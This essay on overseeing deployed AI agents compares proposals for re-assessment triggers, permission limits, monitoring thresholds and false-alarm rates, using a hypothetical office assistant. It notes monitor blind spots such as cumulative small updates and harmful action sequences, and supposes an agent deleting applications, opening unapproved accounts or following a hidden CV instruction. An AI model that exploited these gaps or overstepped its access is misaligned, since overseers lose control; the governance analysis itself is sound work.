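Logs have the disadvantage of recording actions only after they happen. Discovering within a minute that an application was deleted helps if the storage service keeps a copy, but an email to an applicant cannot be taken back. Logs also show only what the assistant has done, and it may have a dangerous ability for months without using it.

Enforced permissions can stop an action whether or not anyone has declared it. The March post from Model Context Protocol likewise describes labels as hints and leaves guarantees to network controls and sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment. The office assistant's change plan already required a read-only login. The company could also let the workspace reach only listed network addresses, so that the assistant could not open an account with a service that nobody has approved. Nannini and colleagues also want providers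 to limit an agent's privileges outside the model, where a hidden instruction in a CV cannot change them.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, gives the example of GitHub's system for automated software work, in which the MCP server can only read. A separate job with its own permissions makes any changes, and a gateway controls which tools the agent can see. This arrangement would suit much of the office assistant's work, since searching documents and moving files don't need to share a login.

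Employers loosen restrictions on agents because restrictions make them less useful. According to the March post, only about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server. An employer that wants its assistant to tidy old files has to let it delete some of them, and that permission covers a job application as well as an outdated menu in the same folder. Moving the applications to a folder that the assistant cannot write to would solve this, but somebody has to foresee the problem.

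Permissions can change as easily as tools, so the company should store the logins' rights and the list of allowed addresses with the manifest, and fingerprint them too. If an administrator later gives the read-only login the right to delete, every tool entry may still match, and only the record of permissions would show that the assistant can now remove a candidate's application.

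## Proposed triggers for assessing a deployed agent again

The software company can tell from a stored manifest and a record of permissions that its office assistant has changed, but it still has to decide which changes to act on. A re-assessment trigger is an event or measurement that obliges someone to check whether the original risk judgment still holds. Any proposal for such triggers must specify what event counts, who detects it, who decides what it means, what that person must redo, and whether the agent may run in the meantime.

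### Four proposals from 2026

Nannini and colleagues propose the most technical scheme, for high-risk agents under the AI Act. It adds two steps to their versioned snapshots and continuous monitoring. First, the monitoring software triggers a re-assessment if a measurement passes a set threshold. The provider then follows a written procedure to decide whether the change is a substantial modification, so passing the threshold does not necessarily lead to a new conformity assessment.

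The snapshots have to be replayable. If the recruitment assistant rejects more applicants in June than in January, the provider can run the same applications through both versions and see whether the assistant or the applicants changed. Nannini and colleagues don't specify the thresholds, so a provider would have to set its own.

CERRE proposes periodic review of minor updates as a backstop, in case their combined effect amounts to a substantial modification. It does not set an interval, and it cautions that the benefit must be weighed against the extra work for companies.

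The widest list of triggers comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The current version, 1.5, dates from May and added recommendations on managing changes. An organisation should define four kinds of trigger:

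- technical, such as a new model or a modified tool;
- environmental, such as a change in the business;
- performance, such as unusual behaviour or worse results;
- regulatory, such as a new legal requirement.

IMDA then matches the review to the risk. A refined prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may need a new risk assessment immediately. The prompt example could mislead, because one added sentence telling the assistant to rank job applicants may matter more than a new model. That sentence should get the strictest review, but it will only get one if the person who adds it realises that it affects hiring.

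*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) proposes shifting oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that divides a job among several agents and combines their results. This software is often an agent itself, and its mistakes can spread to every agent it supervises. For example, the office assistant might have separate agents for calendars, documents and email. If the coordinator starts sending CVs to the document agent for comparison, no agent has gained a tool, and the change shows only in how the coordinator assigns work.

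For high-risk uses, Hacker and Holweg propose that the law or official guidance set minimum intervals between human reviews, define what the reviews cover and require a record of the results. They also expect deployers to need partly automated monitoring, since agents may work too fast for people to follow in real time. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, points out that shared protocols let agents from different providers work together, so there may be no single company in charge of the whole job. Watching the coordinator is less useful in such cases.

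| | Nannini and colleagues | CERRE | IMDA | Hacker and Holweg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Behaviour beyond a set threshold | A set period passing | A technical, environmental, performance or regulatory change | A minimum interval passing |
| Who detects it | The provider's monitoring software | No detection needed | The organisation using the agent | No detection needed |
| Who decides | The provider, by a written procedure | Left open | The organisation using the agent | The deployer |
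| What they redo | An internal review, then a conformity assessment if the change is substantial | A review of the updates together, then a conformity assessment if they are substantial | A light review, a full review or a new risk assessment | A documented oversight review |
| Whether the agent may run meanwhile | Left open | Left open | Depends on the seriousness of the alert | Left open |

### Running the agent during a review

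IMDA recommends leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review but pausing the agent after a serious one until a person has examined it. After a catastrophic malfunction, the organisation may have to shut the agent down and use a fallback. IMDA also suggests blocking any new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval rule. The office assistant would then have to stop at the transcription service's registration form (change 3) and ask someone.

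Undoing a change is often enough, and pausing the whole assistant because one connector changed would leave a few hundred staff without a calendar tool. If the file-storage connector gains a delete function (change 4), the harness can block that function while everything else runs as assessed. If the assistant's memory has gone wrong, the company can restore an earlier snapshot, though it would also lose useful notes and could not take back emails already sent. A change of purpose is harder to undo because it may exist only in what people ask the assistant to do. The employer would have to tell its personnel staff to stop asking it to compare candidates.

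*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, calls for oversight of each action as the agent takes it. The post argues that an agent can pass every test before deployment and still do harm through a series of actions that each look innocent. Checking actions before they run would offer some protection while a review is under way. But software that checks each action separately could miss such a series, so the checks would also have to cover the agent's earlier actions.

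### Which triggers catch the four changes

The proposed triggers can be sorted into changes of access, changes of purpose, changes of behaviour, incidents and elapsed time. CERRE also lists weaker safeguards and new arrangements for human oversight among the changes that can alter a system's risk. These can reasonably be treated as changes of access, since they widen what the agent can do unchecked. If the employer lets the assistant send emails that a person used to read first, the effect is much like giving it a new tool.

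| Trigger | Change 1: applicant database | Change 2: software package | Change 3: outside account | Change 4: expanded tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes, if someone records the connection | Only if the workspace reports installations | Only if someone logs or restricts network connections | Yes, if the supplier declares the new function |
| Purpose | Yes, if someone notices staff comparing candidates | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
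| Behaviour | If the checks include work with applications | If the package alters results or actions | If the checks cover contact with new services | Usually only after the assistant uses the function |
| Incident | After a complaint or a leak | After harm | After a leak or an unexpected bill | After someone misses a file |
| Elapsed time | At the next review | If reviewers inspect the workspace | If reviewers look for accounts | If reviewers compare the tool lists |

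Access triggers are usually the earliest because they can fire before the agent uses a new ability. They are also fairly easy to automate, except when they have to cover what the assistant does with a general-purpose tool. To catch changes 2 and 3, the software company has to monitor the workspace itself.

Purpose triggers address the main danger of change 1, but when a personnel officer asks for a comparison instead of a summary, there is no obvious event for software to detect. The employer could examine a sample of requests, which would reduce its staff's privacy somewhat, or ask the department every few months how it uses the assistant.

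Incidents can reveal dangers that nobody foresaw, but only if somebody recognises them. A job applicant who never gets an interview usually can't tell whether an AI assistant left a qualification out of a summary of their application. Reassessing an agent only after complaints would therefore work better for deleted files than for unfair treatment.

Reviews at fixed intervals don't depend on detecting a change, but they can come late. If reviews take place every six months and a change is equally likely on any day, it will go unreviewed for three months on average. The employer could fill many jobs in that time. A fixed interval works better as a backstop for changes that other triggers miss than as the only trigger.

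### Ten updates below the threshold

Some of the changes that CERRE discusses look like routine maintenance. A personnel department might use the vendor's settings to lower the cut-off for a shortlist, or retrain a system on the past year's applications. Retraining might slightly change how well the system works for different groups, and the department might retrain it again a year later.

Suppose that a provider reviews any update that raises the recruitment assistant's error rate by more than 5% of its present level. It then makes ten updates that each raise the rate by 2%. None of them reaches the threshold, but together they multiply the error rate by:

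1.02<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.22

The assistant's mistake rate has risen by about 22%, for example from 50 to about 61 in every 1,000 applications. The provider has followed its rule each time, but the rule compares each version only with the one before it.

Comparing each version with the one originally assessed would solve much of the problem. The error rate would be 4.04% above the original after two updates and 6.1% above it after three, when the provider would have to start a review. The provider would discover the problem seven updates earlier with the same threshold.

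The provider may not be able to measure such small steps. With a conventional statistical test, it would need about 750,000 test applications for each version to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 5.1%, but about 7,000 to distinguish 5% from 6.1%. Both figures assume a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both versions on the same applications would usually reduce the numbers. A periodic review can therefore find the combined effect of several updates even if each one's effect was too small to detect in practice.

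This is a good argument for CERRE's backstop, although many series of updates will be harmless and some will improve the assistant. The provider can reduce the work of each review by keeping the original test applications and running them again. It should also add new ones, since an assistant can adapt to the old tests while getting worse at current applications.

### Two needless reviews a day

A more sensitive check misses fewer changes but raises more false alarms. Consider a software company that checks the behaviour of 200 customers' assistants every day. Its check has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so on any day an unchanged assistant has one chance in a hundred of failing. The expected number of needless reviews is:

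200 × 0.01 = 2 a day

That is about 730 a year. If the company ran ten independent checks on each assistant, all with the same false-alarm rate, about 19 unchanged assistants a day would fail at least one.

Whether two needless reviews a day are too many depends on how often something is really wrong. The next table assumes that one assistant in 1,000 changes harmfully on a given day, or one case every five days on average among the 200. Both this rate and the detection rates are invented.

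| | Sensitive check | Less sensitive check |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of harmful changes detected | 90% | 60% |
| Needless reviews | 2 a day | 1 every 5 days |
| Harmful changes missed | 1 every 50 days | 1 every 12 or 13 days |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1 in 12 | About 3 in 8 |

With the sensitive check, reviewers would dismiss eleven false alarms for every real one, and they might start to dismiss the real ones too. IMDA recommends tracking how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, because few objections and very fast answers can be signs of careless approval. These measures are ambiguous when most alarms are false, since a careful reviewer would also clear most of them. The company could learn more by occasionally planting a known fault and seeing whether reviewers find it.

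Repeating a failed check before calling a person would remove many false alarms with little extra work. If the errors were independent, an unchanged assistant would fail twice in a row once in 10,000 times, or about once every 50 days across the 200 assistants. But real errors are often related. A busy hiring season might make many assistants behave unusually for weeks, and repeating the check would not help.

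The company could use different settings for different behaviors. It could accept frequent false alarms for functions that delete files or spend money, and use a less sensitive check for the style of meeting summaries. After a small shift, it could also notify users instead of conducting a review, as Ferrario and Hatherley propose.

### Standards, security advice and early use

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC could make some of these triggers more precise. Nannini and colleagues expect the bodies' draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight to address the boundary between planned adaptation and unforeseen change. Under the draft on risk management, providers would consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is in operation. But Nannini and colleagues also cite a report in which the Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards would probably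 not fully address the risks of agents.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency addresses the problem with threat models, which describe how an attacker might compromise a system. IMDA draws on the agency's advice to update these models regularly and to trace how untrusted data can move through an agent's work. For the office assistant, tracing the data would show a path from an applicant's CV to an outgoing calendar invitation. A new path like this would be a sensible trigger for reassessment because it links a change in access to a specific danger.

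Organisations already use parts of these schemes. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, gave its staff two coding agents in October 2025 but initially blocked them from connecting to MCP servers. IMDA reports that while connections were blocked, GovTech set up central logging, prepared a way to connect to approved servers and had testers attack the safeguards. In May 2026, it was starting to extend the agents to other government agencies and planned to add servers gradually, starting with one for the design program Figma.

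Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, checks whether to trust an MCP server when a user first connects it. This check would help with a new connection but would not by itself catch change 4, in which a trusted connector later gains a function. CodeBuddy can also ask for fresh approval when a command resembles one the user has already allowed but appears riskier. For example, if a user has allowed it to fetch a web page, it may ask again before running a command that fetches the page and then writes a file.

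Dayos, a company that automates office work, has an agent that resolves simple, reversible IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. A reviewer audits a sample of these cases biweekly, which could reveal a gradual decline that no single request would show.

These examples come from the organisations themselves and mostly describe procedures. They show that companies can run such reviews alongside ordinary work, but they are weak evidence of how many important changes the reviews catch.

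### Hard limits on access

Alternatively, the employer could prevent most of the changes by giving the agent a read-only login, limiting it to approved network addresses, showing it only interview times from the applicant database, and banning it from installing packages. The original risk judgment would then remain valid for longer, and fewer events would require a new one.

IMDA prefers limits enforced in software to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may not follow. One of its examples is the drug company MSD, which by default confines agents built into other companies' software to the product they come with. An agent in a sales program could then work with the sales records there but could not access MSD's other systems. This lets MSD use these agents without testing every combination of products.

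The law could also impose limits. Hacker and Holweg propose a list of transactions that no agent may conclude, or that need stronger safeguards, such as selling a company's core assets or making commitments above a set value. They compare this with German commercial law, under which even a person with general authority to act for a business cannot sell the whole business. Their example threshold of €1 million would protect a company from a ruinous mistake but would not stop an assistant from opening a free trial account.

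The main objection to hard limits is that they remove much of what makes an agent useful. An assistant that cannot install a package may be unable to open an old file, and one that sees only interview times cannot help a personnel officer find an applicant's certificate. IMDA notes that fixed permissions are poorly suited to complex work because the access an agent needs may vary with the task and the risk. Staff who find the limits too inconvenient may also switch to a less restricted product.

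The loss of benefit can be modest if the work is easy to classify. At Dayos, the agent handles about 60% of IT requests alone. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. It does not touch the remaining 10%, which includes security and permission changes. Most of the benefit remains because a password reset is easy to distinguish from a security change. Office requests are harder to classify, since "sort out Thursday's interviews" might mean moving a meeting or choosing whom to invite.

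Temporary permissions reduce the conflict. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that limits which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer. Special hardware enforces those limits. The employer in the running example could similarly give its assistant access to applications for one two-week hiring round. The access would end unless somebody renewed it, and each renewal would be a good time to check what the assistant had been doing with the applications.

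Agents with hard limits still need their behaviour checked. Even if the assistant can read only the applications for one job and cannot send or delete anything, its summaries may gradually become less favourable to people with career breaks. The employer also has to reassess the assistant whenever a limit is loosened, because the original judgment relied on that limit.
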